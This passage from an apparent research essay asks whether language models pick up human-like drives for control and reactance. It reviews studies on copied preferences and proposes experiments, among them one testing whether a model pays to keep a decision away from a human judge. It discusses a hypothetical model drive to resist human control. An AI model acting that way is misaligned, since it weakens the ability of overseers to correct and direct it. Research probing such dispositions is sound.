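Language models first learn by predicting human writing, which is full of people who resent being told what to do. A model could learn to make speeches like the council's about self-government without being willing to turn down the company's $25 million. It might also learn to turn down the money, because people in stories often do.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) tested how far models copy human preferences when doing so lowers the expected value of their choice. Researchers told ChatGPT and Qwen which currency people preferred, then let them choose between a safe payment in that currency and a gamble. When the safe payment didn't reduce the expected value, 37.5% of the model runs took it. When it halved the expected value, 17% still did. The models were given the preference in their instructions, so the study doesn't show what they absorb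 from training. But it suggests that a copied preference can influence decisions even when following it lowers the expected value, and that this influence weakens as the loss grows.

Other evidence suggests that models don't simply inherit human tastes. The unusual weight on gains also appeared in a model trained only to predict text, although *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* treats that result as preliminary. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) argues that models decide well but learn differently from people. Later training could also strengthen or remove anything a model picked up from text.

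Researchers could look for where a drive comes from by measuring the same model's excess payments for control before and after each stage of training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Researchers could also ask the model to play different characters. If it paid for control as a rebel but not as a clerk, it would probably be imitating people rather than acting on a stable drive. A stronger but more expensive test would be to train two models that differ only in how much writing about freedom and resistance they learn from.

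### The missing experiments

Nobody appears to have given language models the door game with free reopening. An experimenter could rule out a misunderstanding by first letting the model reopen several doors, then checking that it correctly predicts what will happen to the next one.

No one appears to have tested models for reactance by comparing an option that a person threatens to remove with an equally valuable one that is about to disappear by accident. As in tests on people, the threat would have to carry no information about the option or later threats.

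The studies of framing, loss aversion and long menus also didn't test whether models would give up points to keep control of a decision. An experimenter could test this by giving a model the plan worth 4 or −3, a judge with an error rate of 2/7, and the option to give up some points to keep the decision. The points would have to matter to the model, for example because it needs them to finish a task. The experimenter could then vary whether the judge is a person, a simple program or another copy of the same model, while keeping the error rate the same. A calculating agent would hand over the decision in every case, while a model that was reluctant only when the judge was a person might dislike human control in particular.
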